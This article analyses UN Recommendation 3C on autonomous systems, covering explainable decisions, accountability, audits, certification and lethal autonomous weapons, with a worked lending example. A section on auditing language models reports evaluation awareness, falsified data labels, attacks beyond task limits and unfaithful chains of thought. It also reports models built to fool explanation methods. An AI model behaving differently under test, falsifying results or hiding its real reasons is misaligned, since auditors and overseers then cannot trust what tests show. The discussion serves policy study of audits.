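# Recommendation 3C of the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation: autonomous intelligent systems

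## Where Recommendation 3C came from and what it says

Recommendation 3C is a four-sentence passage on artificial intelligence (AI) in *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019), the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation's report to the UN Secretary-General. The Panel called for automated systems whose decisions people can explain, human accountability for the use of those systems, audits and certification, and a ban on leaving life-and-death decisions to machines. Most of the report's other ten recommendations deal with internet access, digital inclusion, cyber security and mechanisms for international cooperation.

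### The Panel and its mandate

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the Panel in July 2018. The Panel used "digital cooperation" to mean joint work on the social, ethical, legal and economic effects of digital technology. Guterres asked the members how such work could help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that 193 states endorsed in 2015, and what models of governance might suit the digital world. The members concluded that technology had developed faster than the arrangements for governing it, even though they counted more than a thousand such arrangements.

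The Panel had 20 members, including its co-chairs, the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Alibaba founder Jack Ma. The UN's web page *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* also lists ministers from the United Arab Emirates, Norway and Botswana, Vinton Cerf of Google, the economist Jean Tirole, the digital rights advocate Nanjira Sambuli and Edson Prestes, a Brazilian professor of informatics. All members served in a personal capacity, so their agreement did not bind their governments or employers. (EuroDIG's *Digital Cooperation* (2019) gives a figure of 22 experts, which probably includes the two heads of the secretariat, Amandeep Singh Gill and Jovan Kurbalija.) A commentary from the Association for Progressive Communications described the members' backgrounds as mostly IT-related and the balance of gender and region as reasonable. It also said that everyone had wondered whether the Panel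 would be a talking shop.

The Panel met in person three times, in September 2018, January 2019 and April 2019, and several more times online. It gathered views from governments, companies, civil society and academics at existing conferences, and put out an open call for contributions. One submission, *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, by Kemp, Cihon and other researchers at Cambridge and Oxford, argued that digital cooperation had to rest on effective international governance of AI. The Panel delivered its report on 10 June 2019.

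The report is advisory. No state signed Recommendation 3C, and a company can ignore it without breaking the law. The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation's *Terms of Reference of the Panel* called for the report to contribute independently to public debate and help member states in their own consultations. The terms also required the panel's members to respect existing UN structures and the prerogatives of governments, engineers and industry.

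Not every Panel member necessarily agreed with Recommendation 3C. The Panel endorsed the report as a whole but stated, and repeated in the final chapter, *Recommendations*, that some members did not support every recommendation. The members explained their differences on some subjects, such as digital identity schemes and the rival models for global digital governance. They noted no disagreement on autonomous systems, but they published no votes, so an outsider cannot tell whether all 20 backed 3C. Such disclaimers are common in UN expert reports. In *Governing AI for Humanity*, a later report, the members of the UN's AI Advisory Body also stated that nobody was expected to endorse every point.

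### The four sentences

The first sentence contains two demands: an autonomous intelligent system should be designed so that its decisions can be explained, and people should be accountable for its use. A developer could meet the first demand by making explanation possible. The Panel left open whether anyone must then provide the explanation, and whether it is owed to the person affected, a regulator or an engineer. The demand for accountability covers only "use". Elsewhere in the report, the Panel argues more broadly, counting the design and training of a system among the acts for which people might try to escape blame.

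In the second sentence, the Panel recommended that audits (examinations against stated criteria) and certification schemes (formal statements by an authorised body that a system meets a standard) monitor whether AI systems comply with engineering and ethical standards. It wanted these standards to be developed through "multi-stakeholder and multilateral approaches". Multilateral work takes place between governments, while multi-stakeholder work also includes companies, civil society, academics and engineers. The Panel held that the two approaches could reinforce each other, and observed that only governments can make laws. It gave no rule for cases where a standard is acceptable to industry but not to governments, or the reverse.

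The third sentence reads in full: "Life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines." It lists no exceptions and defines none of its terms. Weapons are the obvious case and the only one the Panel argued for, but the words could equally cover software that rations intensive care or steers a car. In its final chapter, the Panel restated the rule with people as the grammatical subject and added the word "never". This version is a little stronger and makes clear that humans do the delegating.

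The last sentence calls for further cooperation with many stakeholders on how to design and apply these standards, and principles such as transparency and non-bias, in different social settings. The Panel thus in effect conceded that the principles had no settled content yet. What counts as bias may differ between a hospital and a bank, and 3C leaves others to work out such differences.

The Panel did not define "autonomous intelligent systems", either alongside the recommendation or in the section supporting it, and it switched to "AI systems" in the sentence on audits without explaining the change. The phrase most naturally means software or machines that make decisions or act without a person directing each step. That includes both a program that scores loan applications and an armed drone, and the Panel's examples cover the same range.

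Hattotuwa, Weekes and colleagues (2018) had warned the Panel about the word "autonomous". Their submission from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, *High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, pointed out that four years of UN talks on autonomous weapons had produced no agreed meaning of "autonomy", and that opinions had diverged further. They proposed treating the word as a proxy for the loss of human control and responsibility, and working on binding principles for AI research instead of definitions. In their view, the lack of a definition matters less than it seems, provided that the duty to keep control is clear. Recommendation 3C does not define "autonomous", and it does not state that duty very clearly either.

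### The reasoning in the body of the report

The Panel argues for 3C in a few paragraphs of section 3.1, which covers human rights and human agency. The Internet Governance Forum, the UN's meeting place for internet policy, put the full text online as *Report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2019) and opened it to public comment.

The Panel began by observing that people hand over more and more decisions to software, from the route to work to the choice of dinner. This saves time, but algorithms have also become good at manipulating choices, and they can discriminate. According to the Panel, algorithms may reflect their creators' biases, and gaps in the training data may automate existing patterns of discrimination. The effect is often too subtle to notice, but the consequences are serious when a system helps to decide who gets a home loan or a public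 service such as health care. Even after people find the harm, correcting it can be complicated.

Legal systems assume that one can trace a decision to a person. The Panel warned that people who design, train, adapt or deploy an autonomous system could evade responsibility for what it does. Liability in a given case might fall on the developers, those who chose the training data or those who decided to deploy the system, and the Panel did not choose between them. It considered the problem most serious in lethal autonomous weapons, and supported Guterres's call for a ban on machines that can take lives without human involvement.

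In endnotes 121 to 130, the Panel cited well-known books on bias and its effects, including Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* and Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*. It also cited a Harvard Law School news item on the difficulty of redress, a 2018 paper by the ethicist Wendell Wallach on evaded responsibility, and a speech by Guterres and a UN news story on the weapons ban. These sources provide respectable support for the claim that harm occurs but much less for the remedies, since none of the ten notes cites a test of whether explainable design or certification reduces the harm. Section 3.1 does not mention audits. The closest the Panel came to arguing for them was in the next section, on trust, where it listed ideas from its contributors, including external audits of how technology companies design and deploy their products.

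Recommendation 3C omits two safeguards that the Panel included in section 3.1: that people should use autonomous systems only with "extreme caution" for decisions that affect anyone's rights or social and economic opportunities, and that individuals should have a meaningful opportunity to appeal. The omission matters because governments mostly replied to the recommendations rather than the rest of the report, and many copied them out and answered them one by one. Appeal is also the safeguard that most directly helps the person affected by a decision. If a bank's software wrongly refuses an applicant a loan, learning the reason and who is answerable does her little good unless she can get a new decision.

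### Demands without an addressee

Recommendations 3A and 3B name who should act. In 3A the Panel urged the Secretary-General to start a review of how human rights standards apply to new technologies, and in 3B it called on social media companies to work with governments, civil society and human rights experts. In 3C the Panel set out what should happen on design, audits and delegation, but not who should be responsible. For example, it did not say whether companies should meet the design demands voluntarily or governments should require them to. The closing call for cooperation mentions "multiple stakeholders", a term that covers almost everyone. Recommendation 3C also has no deadline, whereas recommendation 1A, on affordable internet access, has a target year of 2030.

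The main drawback is that nobody can be shown to have failed to carry out 3C. A government can welcome the recommendation and leave the work to industry, while industry waits for a standards process that no particular body is required to convene. Anyone measuring progress has to look at what other bodies did under their own mandates, and can rarely show that those bodies acted because of 3C.

The Panel did not explain why 3C names no duty-bearer, but several pressures may have discouraged it from doing so. Its terms of reference required it to respect the prerogatives of states and industry. Its members included ministers and technology executives, and naming a duty-bearer would have meant choosing between regulation and self-regulation. It had also left open who should be liable when a system does harm. And it favoured what it called soft governance, meaning values, standards and certification,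 which it thought should not wait for agreement on binding rules. However, these pressures also applied to 3A and 3B, where the Panel did name someone. The difference may lie in how much it was asking for, since it is easier to ask a named party for a review or a dialogue than to make one responsible for how every autonomous system is built.

The replies from governments suggest that the choice would have been divisive. The German Government (2019) supported global ethical standards but called non-binding ones insufficient, and thought that binding legal rules might be necessary in certain areas. The UK Government, commenting on the Panel's general approach to regulation, said that the traditional method of negotiating resolutions and treaties between governments was not fit for purpose. Global Partners Digital, a British digital rights organisation, responded with *The UN Secretary General's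 High-Level Panel report on Digital Cooperation* (2019). In an item evidently meant for 3C, it suggested using the human rights framework to put ethical standards into practice. That would have partly filled the gap, because human rights treaties are already addressed to the states that ratified them.

### How much consensus there was in 2019

In section 3.1 the Panel presented 3C as support for an "emerging global consensus". The claimed consensus covers explainable decisions and human accountability, but not audits, certification or the rule on life and death. The Panel gave no source for the claim.

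The Panel could cite a good deal of agreement on those two points. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, had been running an initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems, and its guidance, *Ethically Aligned Design*, includes transparency and accountability among its principles. The Panel cited that document, but only as an example of work on bias and similar problems. In May 2019 the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and six other states adopted AI Principles that include transparency, explainability and accountability. These principles also provide for people to challenge an outcome that harms them, which is close to the appeal that the Panel left out of 3C. An expert group set up by the European Commission had published guidelines in April. The European External Action Service and European Commission's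 *EU Response to the UN HLPDC* (2019) lists the requirements in those guidelines, including human oversight, transparency and accountability.

"Emerging" was therefore fair, but "global" is harder to defend, because these texts came from overlapping groups of governments and experts and so count for less than the same number of independent agreements would. The EU's officials noted the strong alignment of the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G20 with their own approach, but wrote that they wanted it to reach "beyond developed economies" and to build an international consensus, which implies that in October 2019 they did not think they had one. The follow-up team of the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which collected written comments from more than eighty governments and organisations, recorded a similar complaint that the people shaping the debate on AI regulation sat mostly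 in rich, data-heavy countries, although the Global South had the most to gain and to lose. Some respondents also worried about companies testing risky systems on vulnerable populations in poorer countries, a practice that 3C does not mention.

Agreement was weaker on the rest of 3C. *Main conclusions of EuroDIG's stakeholder consultation* (Carvell, 2019) summarised the European comments and found strong support for ethical guidelines in general. But several respondents thought it was too early for detailed proposals on auditing and certification while the EU, the OECD, the G7 and others were still at work. Germany also wanted to wait for their results.

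The UK Government accepted explainable design, provided it did not prejudge which technical paths developers might take. It asked for further consideration of liability and of machine decisions that may affect human life, and said that the answer "should reflect local norms". This position falls well short of the flat prohibition in 3C. The commenters on autonomous weapons whose views the follow-up team summarised were also more cautious than the Panel. They wanted "some degree of human involvement in the use of force" and asked for principles to define it.

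## Explainable decisions, accountable people, audits and certification

An invented lender, simple enough to check by hand, shows how 3C's demands for explanation, accountability, audits and certification depend on one another. The lender scores every applicant with one formula:

score = 0.5 × yearly income in thousands − 2 × missed payments

It approves anyone who scores 20 or more. An applicant with an income of 44,000 and two missed payments on earlier debts scores 22 − 4 = 18, so the lender refuses her. She would have scored 20 and got the loan with either one fewer missed payment or an income of 48,000.

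With that explanation, she knows what to dispute if she made one of the "missed" payments on time, and how far short she fell if the record is right. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, because it names a change that would have altered the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice came close to endorsing this kind of explanation in February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The judges held that a company may explain a decision by telling the person how different data would have changed the result, but that handing over a complex formula is not an explanation.

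Suppose the lender approves 60 of 100 applicants from one ethnic group and 42 of 100 from another, so the second group's approval rate is 0.70 of the first's. None of the 98 people refused could discover this from their letters, which would be accurate but mention only income and missed payments, the only factors in the formula. An auditor with all 200 decisions could find the gap in minutes and calculate that chance alone would produce one this large only once or twice in a hundred such samples.

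The gap does not prove that the lender is treating anyone unfairly, because the second group may earn less on average and income may really predict repayment. But the payment records may also contain more errors for that group. An audit is of little use unless someone is accountable for finding the cause and acting on it, and has the power to change the formula. Certification is for people who will never see the audit, such as an investor who buys the loans.

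### Explaining simple and opaque models

People can read the lender's formula directly, as they can a points table or a short decision tree. The explanation is the model itself, so it always matches what the model did. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones on data in neat columns, such as most loan files. If she is right, a lender loses little accuracy by using a readable model. Readable models do far worse with images, speech or free text. Larger models are also harder to read, since nobody can hold a formula with 400 terms in their head.

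Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a neural network that takes 300 inputs. Its engineers then have to compute explanations after the model makes its decisions. They can search for the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse a decision, which gives a counterfactual like the one above. Or they can divide the score among the inputs by comparing the applicant with a reference applicant. SHAP, a popular method for doing this, averages each input's effect over every possible order of switching the inputs from the reference applicant's values to the real applicant's.

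Under the simple formula, the main reason for a refusal can depend on which reference applicant the lender chooses. Suppose the reference applicant has an income of 50,000 and one missed payment, and scores 23. The refused applicant scores 5 points less, 3 because of her lower income and 2 because of her extra missed payment, so income looks like the main reason. If the reference applicant instead has the same income as hers and no missed payments, and scores 22, missed payments account for the whole difference. Both calculations are correct, so the lender's choice of reference determines which reason comes first in the letter. A lender that fears a discrimination claim has an obvious motive to choose a reference that puts a legally safer reason first.

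A dishonest builder can also design a model to produce misleading explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that decided by race, while LIME and SHAP, two methods for explaining a model's decisions, pointed to harmless features. Both methods feed a model artificial cases, which look different enough from real ones that a classifier can detect them and switch to an innocent rule. Explanations computed afterwards are therefore evidence about an opaque model, and someone still has to check them.

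### Reasoning written by language models

The lender could also give the whole file to a language model and ask for a decision with reasons. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text reads like an explanation, but it is one only if it is faithful, meaning that it mentions what actually influenced the answer.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured this in 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, by planting hints in 498 multiple-choice questions. Some hints played on a model's tendency to agree with the user. When a hint changed the answer, he checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Over 41,832 runs, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 53.9% for hints that played on the tendency to agree.

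Another of Young's results matters more for the refused applicant, who would normally receive the final answer. Using a keyword count, Young found that the models acknowledged the hints in about 87.5% of their working but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because Young also found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. But that difference is much too small to explain the 50-point gap between the best and worst models.

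Results were more mixed for a newer commercial model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI put through comparable tests for the model's system card, or safety report, in September 2026. In one set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that seemed independent of the change. Compared with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra cited the change more often in its final answers, although its chain of thought was less informative.

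A reasonable defence of written reasoning is that, in two 2025 studies cited by *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), it tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform the task. This is more reassuring for a long proof than for a loan decision. A capable model can probably get from two or three numbers to a refusal without writing anything down, so the reasoning it does write may not reflect the actual cause of the refusal.

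However, the lender can check the model's reasons. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, describes a test in which researchers change the factor that a chain of thought presented as decisive and run the model again. If the model attributed the refusal to missed payments, the lender can delete one or both missed payments from the file and see whether the answer changes. If it never does, the lender should not send that reason to the applicant. The test takes little enough computation to run before every refusal letter.

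### Who answers for a wrong decision

Any of the Panel's three candidates for liability (developer, data selector or deployer) could be at fault here. The software vendor's code may have counted a single missed payment twice. The code may be sound, but the analysts who set the penalty of 2 points may have used loans from a recession, when many reliable borrowers fell behind. Or the lender may have raised the vendor's recommended pass mark from 18 to 20. The applicant gets the same letter each time and cannot tell these cases apart.

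The most workable rule is probably to hold the lender accountable to the loan applicant in every case and let it recover its losses from the vendor or the data supplier. The applicant knows who the lender is, and only the lender can reverse the decision. The rule is hard on small lenders, which may have to pay for faults they could not have detected in a product whose terms they could not negotiate. Without it, though, the applicant would have to find out which company in the supply chain was at fault.

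Since the 1970s, US law has required lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. Saying that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score is not enough. The law on compensation is less settled. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does cover software, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a wrongly refused loan.

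A common way to show that a human is accountable is to have an employee approve each decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish objected to this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system they barely control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. For example, a loan officer might review 200 scores a day without being able to see how the software reached them, and have to justify every override to a manager. She will approve nearly all of them, and because she signed them, she can be blamed for any that turn out to be wrong.

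The usual reply is that the officer needs access to the inputs, enough time, and the authority to overrule the score without penalty. The EU's AI Act will similarly require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The legal scholar Ben Green doubted that this is enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight expected of them. He wanted agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

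The lender could test this by slipping 50 files with known errors into the officer's queue. Her approval is a useful check if she catches 45 of them, but if she catches only five, it is almost worthless, and the managers who designed the process should answer for the result. The objection is therefore a reason not to rely on the signature as a safeguard, but not a reason to give up on holding people accountable. Still, 3C does not specify which humans are accountable, so a lender could claim to comply by naming the officer.

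### How an audit works

An audit needs a standard set before anyone examines the data. A ratio of 0.70 is neither a pass nor a fail until someone sets a threshold. Under US hiring guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If the lender adopted that rule, it would need at least 48 approvals in the second group and would fall six short. If it set its own threshold after seeing the figures, it could choose one it already met.

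The auditor should also be independent. As in financial auditing, the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid displeasing it. It helps to bar auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit, and to have a regulator that can strike auditors off.

An auditor's findings depend on what she can access. She can calculate the ratio from the decisions alone, but she needs the applicants' files to recalculate the scores and catch a payment that the software counted twice. To learn where the 2-point penalty came from, she needs to see the training data and talk to the engineers. She can compare the groups only if someone has recorded each applicant's group, which lenders often avoid doing or may not lawfully do.

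With this access, our auditor could resubmit files with only the name or address changed and see whether the score moves. She could also check whether people with the same score repay equally often in both groups. If the second group repays more reliably at each score, the formula underrates its members, and the case for changing it is strong. If repayment is equal, the lender has a defence, although the auditor should still look for a formula that predicts repayment just as well with a smaller gap between the groups.

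Someone then has to read the findings and act on them. A recent example comes from SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access to the model on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and sent its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. The testers had versions with different safeguards switched off. With the external filters disabled, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. The test covered only one kind of risk and was much narrower than a full audit, but the testers had good access and their findings led to a change.

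New York City's audit requirement is an example of a rule with weak consequences. Since 2023, employers there who use automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary with ratios like the lender's. Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. The others may not have broken the law, because it gives employers wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools.

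### Certifying procedures and certifying systems

A certificate can cover an organisation's procedures or a particular system, and buyers easily confuse the two. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers procedures. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning an organisation's policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and ways of correcting mistakes. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets out the competence and impartiality that certifiers need to audit organisations against 42001.

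The lender could hold a valid 42001 certificate while its ratio is 0.70. The certifier would have checked that the lender assesses how its software affects people and deals with the problems it finds, but would not normally have calculated the ratio and would not have decided whether 0.70 is acceptable.

To certify the system itself, a body would have to test a particular version of the formula against criteria for its results. An applicant would probably care more about that certificate, but it goes out of date faster. If the lender raises the pass mark from 20 to 22, the certificate no longer covers the system in use. A certificate for procedures survives such changes and typically lasts three years, with yearly checks. A developer that updates its models every few weeks can keep this kind far more easily, which may help to explain why companies advertise 42001 certificates. But it provides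 only indirect evidence about the systems themselves, and 3C calls for monitoring the systems.

### Law and voluntary commitments in December 2026

The EU has gone furthest towards making these demands compulsory. Its AI Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. A vendor that supplies such software to a lender will have to manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that seriously affects them.

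Most of this has yet to take effect. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The Commission had argued for the delay partly because the technical standards were late. Even when the duties apply, providers of credit-scoring systems will be able to assess their own compliance without an outside body. The Act is therefore much closer to 3C on explanation and human oversight than on independent audits.

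The main development in the United States is an accord that six companies developing the most capable models signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

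In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

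This is a real step towards 3C, since an outside auditor at all six companies would be new. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so they may start with no agreed criteria to audit against. Each company hires its own auditor, and Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The internal controls are meant, among other things, to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. That risk is serious, but very different from the discrimination in lending and public services that the Panel had in mind.

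### When a model recognises the test

Those auditors will face a problem that the Panel did not foresee. Anyone who tests 1,000 cases assumes that the system will treat the next 1,000 the same way. That assumption is safe for the lender's formula, which gives the same applicant 18 every time, but less safe for language models, whose chains of thought increasingly mention that the situation might be a test.

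Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, spent three days testing a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage in six simulated settings. In OpenAI's September system card, Apollo reported that the model voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the high setting. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate about 200 times lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 36 of 100. Because Astra voiced this awareness so often and the testing time was so short, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

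For example, suppose a model breaks a rule in 4% of ordinary cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of the tests. The auditor will measure a rate of 2%. She cannot correct this by doubling it, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, so she does not know what share of the tests it recognised.

The trend is in the wrong direction. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of being aware that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, according to highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reproduced in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz thought it safe to assume that future versions will always be aware of being tested unless OpenAI changes course. That claim is stronger than the published figures support, and awareness alone does not show that a model behaves differently. OpenAI also treats it as a separate question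 whether a model acts better because it recognises a test of its alignment.

Tests can also exaggerate a system's danger. The UK's AI Security Institute saw GPT-6 Astra attack simulated targets outside the limits of its task, and noted that the model often considered whether the setting was simulated. If the model attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the targets aren't real, the test overstates the danger. The institute could not yet tell how much this reasoning influenced the model's behaviour, and was running further experiments.

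Auditors can avoid part of the problem by examining records of real use, where there is no test to recognise. The 0.70 in the lending example came from real decisions. For a language model, auditors would need a large sample of logged conversations and actions, which raises privacy problems and may contain no example of a rare but disastrous act. To check for such acts, auditors still have to stage tests realistic enough that the model treats them as ordinary work.

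## Keeping life-and-death decisions with humans

Under Recommendation 3C, life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines. How much this rule forbids depends on what "delegated" means. A person always chooses to switch a machine on, and usually a person also wrote the rules it follows. If that counts as making the decision, nobody has ever delegated a life and death decision to a machine, and the rule forbids nothing. If only the last step before a death counts, the rule may forbid missile defences that navies have used for decades.

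The Panel did not say which reading it meant. A sensible intermediate reading is that a person has kept the decision if she had the information, time and power to decide otherwise about the particular people at risk.

### Who decides in four cases

If a drone sends video to an operator who approves each strike, 3C allows the strikes as long as she can see what she is attacking and can refuse, because the decision is then hers. If the enemy jams the radio link and the drone flies on to the vehicle she selected, the decision is still hers, as it would be with a guided missile. But if the drone loses that vehicle and homes in on another that looks similar, 3C forbids the strike because nobody chose the second vehicle, even though a person approved the mission.

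Once the crew turns on its automatic mode, a warship's defensive gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, can detect and track incoming missiles, and its software chooses which to shoot. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds, which leaves the crew hardly any time to approve each shot. The rule probably does not forbid this, because the missiles carry no people.

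That answer depends on the software recognising missiles correctly. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a US Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. A fully automatic system would not have allowed even that minute. Turning on automatic mode where crewed aircraft are flying is therefore much closer to what 3C forbids.

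In the third case, software produces a list of people to attack and an officer approves each name in seconds. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in 2024 that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by a system called Lavender, mostly to check that the target was male. His sources put its error rate at about 10%. Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the sources were right, an officer could approve 180 names an hour, about 18 of them wrongly, and checking the target's sex would catch few of those errors.

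If an officer approves the software's recommendations without checking them, the software is in effect making the decision. Recommendation 3C would be pointless if it allowed this. An army could plant errors in the recommendations to test whether the officer catches them, as a lender can with a loan officer.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could easily miss this case. Governments discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the CCW's group of governmental experts (GGE on LAWS) provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A system that produces a list for an officer to approve does not fit that description, even if he pays little attention to the list.

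In the last case, a hospital has ten ventilators and fourteen patients who need one, and software ranks the patients by their chance of survival. Doctors still decide if they can see the reasons for the ranking and depart from it, but if staff must treat the top ten, no doctor decides about the eleventh patient, who will probably die. The wording of 3C covers that patient's case, even though it doesn't involve weapons.

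However, hospitals also ration with points tables on paper, and New York State's 2015 ventilator guidelines provide for random selection between patients with equal claims. Few people would call that delegating the decision to a lottery. It is acceptable because identifiable people chose the rule, published it and can defend it. By that standard, 3C permits software that calculates a published score, but forbids an opaque ranking that staff cannot overrule. The EU's AI Act similarly classes emergency triage software as high-risk rather than banning it.

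### Arguments for a prohibition

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that a machine, which has no morality and cannot die, should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, an autonomous weapon wrongs even a soldier it may lawfully kill, because nobody has considered whether he should die. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, urged governments to "reject the automation of killing".

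An artillery crew firing at a map reference also does not consider anyone individually, but its commander has decided to attack that place at that time. Anti-personnel mines are a closer comparison to autonomous weapons, since they explode under whoever steps on them, and most states have banned them.

Campaigners also argue that autonomous weapons weaken accountability. In a statement to the CCW experts, Stop Killer Robots (2026) held that people can only be meaningfully responsible for a weapon if they have meaningful control over it. The accountability gap is clearest in criminal law, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it. A commander who reasonably trusted a well-tested system may have neither when it kills civilians. Defenders of the weapons can answer that the state remains responsible and can pay compensation, but that deters an individual commander much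 less than the prospect of a trial.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, worries most that autonomous weapons are unpredictable. The law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to limit harm to civilians. A commander cannot do either without knowing roughly what the weapon will strike, when and where. Better testing could partly address this concern, although test ranges reproduce few of the unexpected situations that arise in urban combat.

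### Arguments against a prohibition

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or anger and need not shoot first to protect themselves. Russia's delegate took a similar view at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's 2026 review conference, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce harm, but gave no figures.

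The possibility is real, but a machine alone should be compared with a person using the same sensors and software. A drone that recognises a school bus can warn its operator just as well as it can hold its own fire. Choosing the right target is also a different skill from hitting it accurately, and may require noticing that a soldier is trying to surrender.

Speed is a better argument for autonomous weapons, and for missile defence it is close to decisive. It is weaker for weapons that hunt people, because people move much more slowly than missiles. Governments may still say that they need such weapons because their rivals will have them. The ethicist Wendell Wallach anticipated this argument in Carnegie Council's *Creative Reflections on the History & Role of AI Ethics* (2021), and objected that it pushes countries into relying on technologies that make the decisions themselves. Each side's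 faster weapons also leave the other side less time to think.

The main legal objection is that existing law is enough. Russia's delegate said that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons with AI, that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. Austria's delegate replied in effect that this would produce a "myriad of national approaches". That point is hard to answer because existing law mostly governs whom an attacker may strike and with how much care. Two governments can both promise to obey it and still disagree about whether a person must approve a strike.

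Suppose soldiers wrongly killed civilians in ten attacks out of 100, and a machine did so in only five. This would be a good reason to reconsider for anyone who opposed the machine because it was unpredictable, but not for someone who opposed it on grounds of dignity, who would have to defend a rule that led to more civilian deaths. The Panel's unqualified wording fits the dignity argument best, although the Panel mostly argued from accountability.

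### The ICRC's proposal

The ICRC avoids much of this dispute by proposing to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It would ban those whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, and those that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains wording for the second ban, which covers any system triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. The phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

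The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of unlawful killing, including of wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces would adopt these weapons and that armed groups and criminals would obtain them.

Other autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships, which are military at all times. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but later the same day it may be full of commuters, and a weapon with the bus in its target profile could not be relied on to detect the change.

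This proposal would keep the warship's gun legal but ban a drone that hunts soldiers by itself. The rule is narrower than the Panel's but more usable. A machine could still make some decisions that kill people, such as attacking a tank with a crew inside. The ban also would not cover the officer with the target list, unless governments consider his approval a formality.

### The 2026 talks

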